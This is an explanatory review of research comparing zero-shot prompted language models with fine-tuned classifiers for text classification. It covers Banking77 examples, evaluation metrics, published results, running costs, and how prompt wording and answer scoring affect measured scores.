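# Zero-shot prompting against supervised fine-tuning: what comparisons of language models can and cannot show

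## What is being compared when a prompted model is set against a fine-tuned one?

Text classification means assigning a text to one of a fixed set of categories. A classifier might mark a review as positive or negative, sort a news story by topic, or send a customer's message to the team that can answer it. Since the late 2010s, the standard way to build a classifier has been to take a language model, a neural network that has learned the patterns of a language from a large body of text, and train it further on hand-labelled examples. With large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, the user can instead describe the task in words, list the categories, paste in the text and read off the answer. Labelling is slow and often needs experts, so many researchers have compared the two approaches to see whether instructions can replace labelled examples.

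Both approaches start from pretraining, which needs no labels because the words to be predicted are already in the text. Bucher and Martini (2024) explain in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* that BERT-type models typically learn by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides, and GPT-type models by predicting the next word. BERT is an encoder model, which turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers) and usually has a trained classifier added on top. GPT is a decoder, or generative, model, which continues a text. Bucher and Martini call both types large language models, while El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, keep the term for generative models that receive a prompt and return text, which is what most people now mean by it.

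### One message, two systems

Banking77 is a much-used test of this kind. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) released it as a set of 13,083 customer-service queries about banking, sorted into 77 intents, or things a customer might want. Some intents overlap. For example, if a customer has found a lost card and asks whether it still works, the query belongs under linking an existing card, not under lost cards, even though it contains the words "lost card".

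Take one real item: "How do I locate my card?" Its label in the dataset is "card_arrival".

In the encoder system, software splits the message into word pieces and puts a special marker in front. The pieces pass through the network (in the BERT-large model that Casanueva and colleagues used, 24 layers with 340 million adjustable weights in all), and at the end the marker's position holds a vector *h* of 1,024 numbers that stands for the whole message. The classifier on top has one row of weights *w* and one offset *b* for each intent. It computes a score for intent *k*,

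z_k = w_k · h + b_k,

and turns the 77 scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The system returns the intent with the highest probability. Before training, the 77 rows hold random numbers, so the answer is meaningless. Training runs labelled messages through the system, measures the error on each as −log of the probability given to the right intent, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of the pretrained encoder as well as those of the new classifier. Variants that need less computation leave the encoder frozen and either train only the classifier or, as El Assadi and colleagues do, find the labelled messages whose vectors are nearest to the new one and copy their label. These variants still need labelled messages. The smallest training set in the experiments of Casanueva and colleagues has ten per intent, or 770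 in total.

The encoder system learns the boundaries between intents only from the examples, because the intents' names are not part of its input. The classifier represents "card_arrival" as a row number, so replacing all 77 names with numerals would not change its predictions.

In zero-shot prompting, by contrast, the model is given the names of the intents but no examples. Someone first writes a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout into which each message goes. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) contains a template for a version of this task in Wolof, French and English. The template tells the model it is an expert classifier of banking queries, gives the number of intents and their names, and leaves a slot for the customer's query. It then asks for an explanation followed by the exact label. The model continues this text piece by piece, and its weights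 don't change.

A prompted model returns text, and researchers have to decide which label that text corresponds to. Edwards and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, check whether the output matches one of the labels. El Assadi and colleagues require a structured reply with a field that accepts only valid labels. If the reply breaks the rules, they repeat the request up to twice and count the item as wrong if the retries also fail. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, avoids free text by listing the categories in the prompt as numbered or lettered options and taking the option that the model gives the highest probability of coming next. The choice of method affects how borderline replies are scored. For example, "the customer is asking about delivery of a new card" would satisfy a human reader but fail an exact match.

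El Assadi and colleagues ran the message about locating a card through both kinds of system. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled it "lost_or_stolen_card", treating the need to locate a card as a sign that it was mislaid. The cheaper Gemini 3 Flash chose "card_arrival", as did the nearest-neighbour classifier, which had access to labelled examples like "Where is my card?". Pro's reading of the message is reasonable, but it counts as an error because the people who labelled Banking77 filed such messages under delivery, a convention that is visible in the training examples but hardly in the list of label names.

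Few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, falls between zero-shot prompting and fine-tuning. The prompt includes a handful of solved examples, but the weights still do not change. A Banking77 prompt in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) has three queries with their intents, then a fourth query with the intent left blank. Authors count the examples differently. Edwards and Camacho-Collados use "one-shot" to mean one example per label, which would be 77 examples on Banking77. A prompt with three examples in total can illustrate at most three of the 77 intents.

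"Zero-shot" has a loose and a strict sense. Aarab uses the strict one, in which no labelled examples from the test tasks are used to train or select a model. By the same logic, a researcher who tries ten templates on labelled messages and keeps the best one has used labels, even if none appears in the prompt. Aarab adds that public datasets may have been in a model's pretraining text, and that nobody can rule this out because developers only partly document that text.

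### What differs besides the method

Bucher and Martini's set-up is typical enough to show how much differs at once between prompted and fine-tuned models. They compared five fine-tuned models with three commercial generative models on four tasks, including judging the tone of economic news and a party's stance on the European Union.

| | Fine-tuned side | Prompted side |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples of the task | The training part of each dataset | None |
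| Model size | 125 to 435 million weights | 175 billion for GPT-3.5; undisclosed for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus |
| Pretraining | Mostly predicting hidden words | Predicting the next word, then training to follow instructions |
| Architecture | Mostly encoders, with a classifier on top | Generative models |
| Tuning effort | Default training settings, no search for better ones | A written description of the dataset and its categories |
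| Random variation | Three trainings with different seeds, averaged | No training, so no training seed |
| Test items | 200 texts held back from training | The whole dataset |
| Answer | The most probable class | A generated label |

(A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.)

Only the row on labelled examples follows from the definitions of the two methods. Most of the other differences arise because researchers tend to fine-tune small models and prompt large ones. But large generative models can also be fine-tuned, and Aarab prompts models as small as 270 million weights. A study that used the same model both ways would remove the differences in size, pretraining and architecture.

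Whether the bundle is a flaw depends on the question. A bank choosing between two products wants to know how each performs as a whole, with whatever data and size it has. El Assadi and colleagues defend their unequal comparison on these grounds, describing it as one between "deployment pipelines as practitioners meet them, not intrinsic ceilings". The same results are hard to use for a researcher who asks whether examples teach a task better than instructions do, because any row of the table might explain a gap.

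Tuning effort is the hardest difference for readers to check. Researchers tune a supervised model by trying out settings such as learning rates and layer sizes, and a prompted one by rewriting the template. Changing only the wording of a prompt can change scores (prompt sensitivity). Papers rarely compare the hours spent on each model.

### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of items given the right label. It is easy to understand, but it can make a useless system look good when the classes are unequal in size. Suppose a test set has 100 messages, 90 about a card's arrival and 10 about a lost card. System A answers "arrival" every time, so its accuracy is 90%. System B gets 80 of the 90 arrival messages and 8 of the 10 lost-card messages right, so its accuracy is 88%.

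Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a class of 10 items counts as much as a class of 90. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R). Precision (P) is the share of items given the label that belong to the class, and recall (R) is the share of items in the class that were given the label. F1 therefore equals twice the number of items correctly given the label, divided by the number given the label plus the number that belong to the class.

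| | Accuracy | F1, arrival | F1, lost card | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| System B | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

A scores higher on accuracy, but B scores much higher on macro F1. Real datasets can be this lopsided. In the data on party positions that Bucher and Martini used, 2,764 of 3,349 snippets fall into the middle of three categories. Always choosing that category gives an accuracy of 0.83 and a macro F1 of 0.30.

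Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that two different formulas are called macro F1. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, while the other averages precision and recall over the classes first and then takes their harmonic mean. For System B the second formula gives 0.77 instead of 0.75, but the two can differ by as much as 0.5. Macro F1 also still depends partly on class sizes. If the test set had 90 lost-card messages instead of 10, and B still got eight in ten of them right, its macro F1 would rise from 0.75 to 0.84 with no change in how the system behaves. So when the prompted and fine-tuned models are tested on different items, as in the table above, a difference in macro F1 can reflect the mix of classes rather than a difference in skill.

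### Four conclusions from one score

Suppose a prompted model scores higher than a fine-tuned encoder on Banking77. People might conclude any of the following, roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

1. This model, with this prompt, beat that encoder on this test set.
2. Prompting is better than fine-tuning for sorting customers' messages (a method claim).
3. Banks no longer need labelled messages to build such a system (a replacement claim).
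4. The model understands what bank customers want (a capability claim).

Had the encoder won, each would have a negative twin, down to "the model does not understand what customers want".

The claim about two systems and one test set requires only that both systems faced comparable items under comparable scoring, and that the gap is larger than chance in the choice of items would produce. Even these conditions can fail to hold. At an accuracy of 0.9 on 200 items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about two percentage points, so a lead of two or three points may be due to chance.

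A method claim adds the assumption that each system fairly represents its method, so that the order would stay the same with another prompt, seed, model or bank's messages. Dietterich (1998) addressed part of this problem in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, which examined five tests of whether one learning algorithm outperforms another on a particular task and found two widely used ones prone to indicating differences that do not exist. Those tests concern a single task and compare algorithms that a researcher can retrain on fresh samples of data. Prompting has no obvious counterpart to a fresh sample, because nobody has defined the population of reasonable prompts from which to draw another one.

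The replacement claim is judged against the user's needs rather than against the rival system. Bucher and Martini describe the promise of generative AI as eliminating "the need for manually labeled training data", but that covers only the labels used for training, and every comparison of this kind also needs a labelled test set. A bank that labelled nothing would not know its error rate and would have no sound way to choose between two prompts. The claim therefore holds only if the prompted system is good enough on the user's own messages, and if any labels still needed for choosing and checking are too few to matter. It neither follows from the method claim nor requires it. A prompted model that scores two points lower than its rival may be an excellent replacement if labelling is expensive, and one that scores two points higher may cost too much to run.

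*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that two sound inferences can fail to form a sound chain, because what one study measured may not be what the next study starts from. A good result on English banking queries and a successful trial of a differently prompted model at a hospital both concern "zero-shot classification", but together they don't show whether the bank's system would work in the hospital.

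A claim about a model's capability needs an argument about what the test measures, an issue psychologists call construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) separate the phenomenon of interest, the task meant to represent it, the metric, and the claim based on the result. On Banking77, the phenomenon might be understanding a customer, the task is choosing one of 77 labels, and the metric is accuracy. The score also depends on whether the model follows the required format, whether its answers happen to match the annotators' conventions, and the quality of the labels, some of which other researchers have criticised. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers commonly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as general capabilities.

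The assumptions also depend on whether the claim is that a model has an ability or that it lacks one. Inferring an ability from a high score assumes that the model had no other way to get the answers, such as having seen the test items in training. Inferring a lack of ability from a low score assumes that the prompt was adequate to bring out whatever ability the model had, which is the problem of elicitation. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer about the card lowers its score on Banking77 but is weak evidence that it failed to understand the question.

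## What have the comparisons found?

### The results of 2024

Two comparisons from 2024 clearly favoured fine-tuning. Edwards and Camacho-Collados tested models on 16 English datasets, from tweets and film reviews to EU legislation. They prompted Flan-T5, a Google model with 780 million weights that was already trained to follow instructions, and two generations of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion weights each. Their main fine-tuned model was RoBERTa, an encoder of the BERT family. Averaged over the datasets and three prompts, Flan-T5 reached a macro F1 of 0.38 with no examples in the prompt, and LLaMA 2 reached 0.26. RoBERTa-large, trained on each full training set, reached 0.66. Even FastText, a simple linear classifier, reached 0.42 when trained on the labels.

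Prompting did better than fine-tuning when labels were scarce. With one example per class, Flan-T5 scored 0.42 and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large 0.28, and fine-tuning kept its lead only on multilabel tasks, where a text can carry several labels at once. In two cases, prompting also beat models fine-tuned on full training sets. GPT-3.5, which Edwards and Camacho-Collados could afford to run on only six datasets, scored 0.73 at spotting irony in tweets, against 0.69 for the best fine-tuned model. On hateful tweets, Flan-T5 scored 0.63 against 0.62. Edwards and Camacho-Collados nevertheless concluded that the results highlight "the need for training data, even in the age of LLMs". That conclusion is about LLMs in general, but apart from GPT-3.5, the models they prompted had at most 7 billion weights.

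Bucher and Martini prompted larger and newer models, and most of the gaps they found were much wider. Their macro F1 scores on the four tasks were:

| Task | Best fine-tuned model | Best of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | Always answering the commonest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of US economic news | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Stance of tweets on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
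| Anger in German political texts | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Parties' positions on the EU | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

They also trained RoBERTa-large on samples of 50 to 1,000 texts. Scores rose quickly and then flattened. They put the turning point at around 200 labels in their conclusion, but at 200 to 500 in their results section. They wrote that fine-tuning small models "remains the superior approach for text classification", without limiting the claim to the kinds of task they had tried.

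Three of the four gaps are hard to accept as reported. On the anger task, which has only two classes, the three commercial models had accuracies between 0.15 and 0.20. Labelling every text angry would have scored 0.29. A model that scores 0.15 must be separating angry texts from calm ones rather well but giving them the wrong labels. Reversing all of GPT-3.5's answers would give 0.85, close to the fine-tuned models' 0.87 to 0.89. A label reversed somewhere between prompt and score would explain the low scores more simply than the task's nuanced semantics, which is the explanation Bucher and Martini give.

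For the tweets, the model had to identify the "attitudinal stance towards the given text", and the prompt did not mention Kavanaugh. For party positions, the human coders' middle category covered criticism of EU policies and demands for reform, but the prompt labelled it "Pro-Leave demands". A model that took that label literally would have put calls for reform in another category, and most of the snippets belong in the middle one. Setting those two tasks aside leaves the tone of economic news, where the gap was 0.06.

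### A tie overall and a gap on classification

El Assadi and colleagues published their results in August 2026, when the prompted models were several generations newer. They tested ten prompted models against 26 embedding models, which give similar texts similar vectors. Only eight of their 37 tasks are classification. The others involve grouping documents by topic, rating how similar two sentences are, deciding whether two texts match, or retrieving the document that answers a query. The overall score is the average of the five category averages. The best prompted model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77.6, and the best embedding model, Octen-8B, scored 77.2.

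El Assadi and colleagues tested whether the difference could be due to their choice of tasks. They resampled their task list with replacement 10,000 times and recomputed the difference each time. The 95% interval ran from −2.4 to +3.1, which includes zero, so neither method was clearly better overall.

The tie combines two opposite results. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on retrieval, with 64.5 against 56.0 for the best embedding model, and trailed on classification, with 85.2 against 90.8. Testing five categories makes it more likely that at least one difference will look significant by chance, so the usual (Bonferroni) correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by five. Of these two results, only the classification one passes the stricter threshold. El Assadi and colleagues call the other three categories statistically even, but the four tasks on matching pairs of texts were too few to tell, with an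 interval for the difference of −13.6 to +5.9.

The best embedding model on classification was Salesforce's SFR-2. Task by task, its accuracy compares with Gemini's as follows:

| Task | Classes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, zero-shot | SFR-2 with labelled examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 98.0 | 97.6 | +0.4 |
| Requests to a voice assistant, by intent | 60 | 84.9 | 86.3 | −1.4 |
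| Toxic comments | 2 | 89.6 | 91.9 | −2.3 |
| Requests to an assistant, by domain | 11 | 95.5 | 98.3 | −2.8 |
| Bank customers' queries (Banking77) | 77 | 85.0 | 90.1 | −5.1 |
| Counterfactual statements in Amazon reviews | 2 | 84.8 | 92.7 | −7.9 |
| Requests to a voice assistant, by scenario | 18 | 79.4 | 90.5 | −11.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 3 | 64.2 | 78.9 | −14.7 |

In the scores El Assadi and colleagues report, the gap is widest on a task with three classes and among the narrowest on the task with 60 intents. These scores do not support their claim that the gap widens on fine-grained tasks, for which they name Banking77 and the 60-intent task, the two with the most classes.

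The errors are a better clue. One reviewer wrote that a book "would be great to have on my tablet". Gemini marked this as counterfactual because the reviewer describes something that has not happened, but the annotators did not count wishes about the future as counterfactual. As with the query about locating a card, this convention is clear from the labelled examples but not from the category's name.

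Only the embedding classifiers had labelled training examples, about 10,000 on Banking77. El Assadi and colleagues add that developers had already trained the leading embedding models on data overlapping the test domains and label sets, so some of their lead comes from that earlier training.

However, having labelled examples did not guarantee a better score than zero-shot prompting. Sixteen of the 26 embedding models scored below zero-shot Gemini 3.1 Pro on classification, although they had the same labelled examples as SFR-2, and the lowest scored 68.6.

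### Would more examples have helped?

El Assadi and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by putting five labelled examples into the prompt of Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy barely changed on film reviews (0.976 to 0.974), and it fell from 0.900 to 0.838 on toxic comments and from 0.700 to 0.682 on tweets. The largest drop was on Banking77, from 0.831 to 0.165. They write that, given these results, "it seems unlikely more would help".

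The experiment is a weak basis for that remark. With only five examples, at least 72 of the 77 intents have none. Flash's zero-shot accuracy on tweets is also inconsistent within the paper, at 0.700 in the ablation and 0.630 in the main results. The prompt could have held far more examples. The authors count about 134,000 tokens (the word pieces that models process) in the whole Banking77 training set, and they put about 400,000 tokens of documents into a single prompt for one of the clustering tasks.

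A drop in accuracy after adding examples can also come from the way the prompt presents them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.4 had to say whether a contract clause contains a promise not to sue. With solved examples in the prompt, the model answered "yes" to 304 of 308 clauses. Its accuracy on a held-out half of the clauses was 53.9%, compared with 92.9% on the same half when the prompt contained only the rule, the clause and the question. The lower figure does not show that labelled examples are useless for contracts, and the Banking77 collapse calls for the same caution.

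In other comparisons, adding a few examples to the prompt has had mixed effects. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three fine-tuned encoders on four standard English benchmarks, running each configuration three times. On SST-2, which contains short excerpts from film reviews, examples raised GPT-4o's macro F1 by 3.5 points and Claude's by 2.6. On news topics, they raised GPT-4o's by 1.7 points but lowered Claude's by 0.8. In *FrenchNews-7* (2026), a benchmark for assigning French news articles to editorial desks, five or seven examples did not improve any of three prompted models.

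*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) shows more clearly what hundreds of labels can do for a prompted model. Šuppa and Kopčan took 24 papers from the main language-processing conferences and replaced each paper's model with Jev, keeping the original test data and metrics. Jev is a commercial model from September 2026 that takes a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option. Where Jev fell short of the published method, they checked how much of the gap 500 labelled training examples (plus a few hundred more for choosing between versions) would close.

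They did this without changing Jev's weights. A language model wrote many variants of the question, some of which showed Jev eight labelled examples similar to the text being labelled. Jev answered the variants on 400 labelled texts. A logistic regression, a small statistical model, then learned to predict the right label from Jev's probabilities, and the search kept the questions whose answers predicted that label best. Over 13 test configurations, this method closed a median of 72% of the gap. An encoder fine-tuned on the same labels closed 59%, and the open generative model Qwen3.8-27B closed 97% after fine-tuning with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights.

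Šuppa and Kopčan developed their search on eight of the 13 configurations, including their test data, which could have inflated its results. But on the five they added after the search was final, the median was again 72%.

So more labels help a prompted model, at least when they are used in a better way than pasting five of them into the prompt. These results also come from giving both methods the same labels, which removes the main inequality in the comparison by El Assadi and colleagues. The optimised questions and the fine-tuned encoder were about equally accurate (equivalent within two points, excluding one dataset on which fine-tuning was unstable). The most accurate system was a large generative model that had been fine-tuned, a combination missing from the older studies. This is stronger evidence for the value of labels than for the superiority of small encoders.

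### What the systems cost to run

Running the 37 tasks once cost El Assadi and colleagues $154 in fees for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.11 in rented computing for Octen-8B, a ratio of 1,431. Under other assumptions about hardware and prices, the ratio ranges from 338 to 2,424.

The ratio covers the whole benchmark, not just classification, and so includes retrieval tasks for which the prompt contained an entire collection of documents. It also depends heavily on which model is prompted. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $3.16, about 29 times as much as Octen-8B, and its classification score of 81.9 was only 3.3 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Part of the expense may be avoidable. Between 28% and 81% of the reasoning models' cost went on text they generated while working towards an answer. When El Assadi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash generate less of this text, its accuracy changed by less than a point on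 the three classification tasks they checked.

Valdes Gonzalez gives costs for classification alone. Classifying a million film reviews with a zero-shot prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $1,175, about 36 times the $33 it cost with a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The paper's abstract also claims that fine-tuned encoders are faster by one to two orders of magnitude. In the paper's measurements, the encoders were faster on the shorter texts of the other benchmarks but slower than GPT-4o on the film reviews. GPT-4o typically answered in 345 milliseconds there, compared with 480 for BERT and 622 for RoBERTa, which ran on ordinary processors.

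Neither study includes the cost of labelling. At five cents a label, the 25,000 reviews used to train RoBERTa would cost $1,250 to label, slightly more than the $1,142 it saves over a million requests. That labelling bill would matter little to a company that classifies a million texts a day, but a researcher with only 5,000 texts to sort could use prompting without worrying about the price.

### Results by type of task

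Prompting does best on the sentiment of whole reviews. Valdes Gonzalez measured a macro F1 of 96.5 on IMDB for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without examples and 94.8 for RoBERTa, the best encoder. The difference is many times the variation between runs. With a newer prompted model and a stronger rival, El Assadi and colleagues found almost no difference on the same dataset. (IMDB has been public since 2011, so a model may have met the reviews in training.)

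The advantage does not extend to all sentiment tasks. On the short excerpts of SST-2, BERT scored 94.4 and Claude, given no examples, scored 91.8. On tweets, SFR-2 led by almost 15 points. Tweets can be more ambiguous than long reviews, which usually make the writer's opinion clear. The tweet task also has a neutral class, and the annotators had to decide its boundaries for themselves. Emotions are even harder to classify. According to the survey of earlier work in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), prompted models come close to fine-tuned ones on simple sentiment but fall behind when the labels are fine-grained.

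Fine-tuned models have a small but consistent lead in classifying news by topic. On AG News, which has four topics, RoBERTa scored 94.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.4. On *FrenchNews-7*, the French encoder CamemBERT correctly classified 79.9% of articles from outlets it had not seen in training, compared with 75.3% to 77.8% for three prompted open models. Llama 3.3 was better than CamemBERT at recognising politics and international news. CamemBERT's overall lead came from society and economy articles, where the correct label depends on how publishers divide work between desks. The three open models are not the newest, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

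Fine-tuned models lead by more when the labels are based on distinctions a researcher has defined. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) classifies Reddit users' responses to misinformation by, for example, whether they believe the claim or check it. RoBERTa reached a macro F1 of 0.62, and the best zero-shot model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.50. On responses that express belief, RoBERTa scored 0.52 and Haiku 0.34, while Claude Sonnet, a larger model than Haiku, scored 0.17.

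Šuppa and Kopčan provide the broadest evidence on where prompting wins. With only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of their 46 test sets, counting a shortfall of up to half a point as a match. It did so on five of the six tasks with two possible answers. The wins included judging whether statements are factually correct, recognising when a chatbot has refused a request, and sorting scientific papers into 53 subjects (79.0% against 70.2%). The pattern is not specific to Jev, since decision models from three other companies, including one from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, mostly did well and badly on the same test sets as Jev.

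Eight of these 12 wins came against methods that had not learned from the task's labels, and Jev won every such comparison. Where the published method had learned from the paper's labelled data, Jev matched or beat it on 4 of 38 test sets, and on two of those four the method had learned from only a few examples. The 12 wins are therefore good evidence that prompts can replace hand-built or lightly trained systems, but much weaker evidence that they can replace a fully trained classifier. The proportions would differ in another sample, because Šuppa and Kopčan chose the papers by hand and deliberately included many hard cases.

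Jev lost on all five test sets with more than 300 possible answers. It scored 54.1 against 89.1 when choosing among 352 types of relation between two entities, and 44.0 against 77.0 when choosing among 737 techniques for attacking computer systems. The number of options may matter here, though it didn't with 60 intents, because a prompted model has only a name and a description for each of the 737 techniques.

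Jev fell short on 34 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan looked for the main cause on each. On 18 of them, they judged it to be a rule that the annotators had followed but that the label's name does not express. In a dataset of hateful posts, for instance, the label "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that glorify hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a similar case in a collection of scanned documents, where the category "budget" includes check stubs and requests for campaign contributions.

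Šuppa and Kopčan tried writing the missing rules into the prompt, using 65 sentences that state them, and scores rose by 2.5 points on average. Their fully optimised questions, with the logistic regression on top, gained 14.4 points. Unstated rules therefore account for some of the lead that trained models have on these tasks, but labelled examples evidently contain much more information than anyone has yet put into words. Šuppa and Kopčan also could not predict from a task's description whether its labels were plain enough for a prompt.

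## How much does the result depend on the one prompt that was tested?

Many of the prompted scores in these comparisons come from a single template. For film reviews, Valdes Gonzalez told the models to classify the sentiment of a review and reply only with a digit, 0 for negative or 1 for positive. Another researcher might have asked for the words "positive" and "negative", or put the review before the instruction. Three wordings, two positions for the review, three ways of coding the answer and four layouts would give 72 templates, and the published zero-shot score comes from one of them. Valdes Gonzalez ran that template three times, which shows how much the replies vary from run to run but not how much the score would change with a different template.

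The score from a single prompt is one sample of the scores that reasonable prompts would give. One sample is enough if those scores hardly differ. To find out how much they differ, researchers test many versions of a prompt and often report the spread, which is the highest score minus the lowest.

### Early measurements

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, not the wording. They varied capital letters, spaces, the punctuation after a field's name, and the style of option labels, such as "(A)" or "[A]". They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks, with one or five solved examples in the prompt. The median spread in accuracy across layouts was 7.5 points, and in the worst case LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by 76 points. GPT-3.5 was only a little steadier, with a median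 spread of 6.4 points.

The layout also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the order would reverse by at least two points under another. Layouts that suited one model often did not suit another, so a study that gives every model the same prompt may give some of them an advantage. *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review* (2025), for example, refined one template over several rounds and then used it for all 12 models "to ensure a fair comparison".

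In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with paraphrased instructions, using well over a hundred paraphrases for most tasks. GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases and a member of the team checked them. One instruction asked for a word that "excludes" a given letter. When "excludes" was changed to "lacks", the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL rose from 19% to 81% and that of the smaller Flan-T5-large fell from 54% to 12%, which reversed their ranking.

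They used Kendall's W to measure how consistently the paraphrases ranked the models. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder tasks from the BIG-bench Hard collection. The models in the main experiment had at most 15 billion weights and are long out of date, so the size of these effects is now only of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

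### Estimating a hundred scores for the price of two

Testing many prompts is difficult because it requires so many replies from each model. MMLU, a widely used test, has about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, so trying 100 prompt templates would take about 1.4 million replies per model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that estimates the results from a small fraction of those replies.

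Imagine a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question. PromptEval runs a small selection of cells, chosen so that each template and each question comes up about equally often. It then fits a model from educational testing to the results:

P(template *i* gets question *j* right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j))).

Here θ_i is how well template i works and β_j is how hard question j is. If the two are equal, the predicted chance of a right answer is 50%, and if θ is higher by one, it is 73%. The fitted values give a prediction for every cell that nobody ran. Each template's estimated score is the average of its row, using real results where they exist and predictions elsewhere. In the more accurate versions, θ depends on features of the template's text, so results from one template also affect the estimates for similar ones.

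Polo and colleagues estimated the distribution of scores over 100 MMLU templates with about as much computation as it takes to run two templates in full. The estimates are good near the middle of the distribution, but estimating the extremes takes more data.

PromptEval's formula assumes that a better template is better on every question. Sadrieh (2026) found in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that this is often untrue. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the template and the example, so a template was rarely the best or worst on all of them. These interactions should partly cancel when PromptEval averages over many questions, but they make its predictions for any single question less trustworthy.

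Polo and colleagues also ran the full grid for 15 open models. Within a single subject, scores typically varied by around 10 points across templates. The average score over all 57 subjects varied much less, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. The choice of template may therefore have fairly little effect on an average over many tasks, such as the overall score of El Assadi and colleagues. It can still affect the score for a single task, which is the figure a bank needs if it has one set of messages to sort.

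### How software reads the answer

Some of the variation between prompts comes from the rule that turns the model's output into a score, not from how well the model does the task.

For classification, Aarab uses the older way of scoring multiple-choice questions. The template ends with something like "Answer:", and the software picks whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" is most probable as the next token, without generating any text. As *Look at the Text* (2024) explains, this was reasonable for models like GPT-3, which followed instructions poorly and produced hard-to-interpret text.

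Newer models often begin their answer to a multiple-choice question with a word other than the option letter. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 90% as the first token, "A" 2% and "B" 1%, and would go on to write "The correct answer is B". Software that compares only the probabilities of the option letters records A. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared this method with reading the written answer, using models trained to follow instructions. The two methods often disagreed, and the first-token method was also more sensitive to the prompt's format.

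A variant of the method computes the probability of each option's full text, so the score depends on how the option is phrased. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), researchers wrote several paraphrases of each option and scored the option by the most probable one. This narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores, even in open models with 70 to 120 billion weights, so part of that gap came from phrasing.

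Letting the model write its answer avoids these problems but creates another, because the software must then find the answer in the text. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options. They scored each reply by its first character. Average accuracy fell from 0.80 with ordinary prompts to 0.14 with a prompt that asked the model to reason first. This was below the 0.25 that guessing would give, because replies began with words like "Let" or "First". When they searched the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer", accuracy rose to 0.76.

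The same caution applies to their results on text classification. On the film-review excerpts of SST-2, they report that the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 differed by 92 points between the best and worst of four prompts. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so accuracy with the worst prompt must have been 8% or less on a two-class task, where guessing would get about half right. Unreadable answers or swapped labels are much more likely causes than a prompt that was merely harder to follow, which would not push accuracy so far below chance.

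These failures affect only the prompted model, since a fine-tuned classifier always returns a valid label. El Assadi and colleagues required structured replies, which remove most of this disadvantage.

### How much of the sensitivity is scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the earlier literature. Both early studies used such scoring. Sclar and colleagues used label probabilities, and found even larger spreads when they switched to matching the text of the answer. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching on many of their tasks.

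Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers in the traditional way and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched. Under label-probability scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005.

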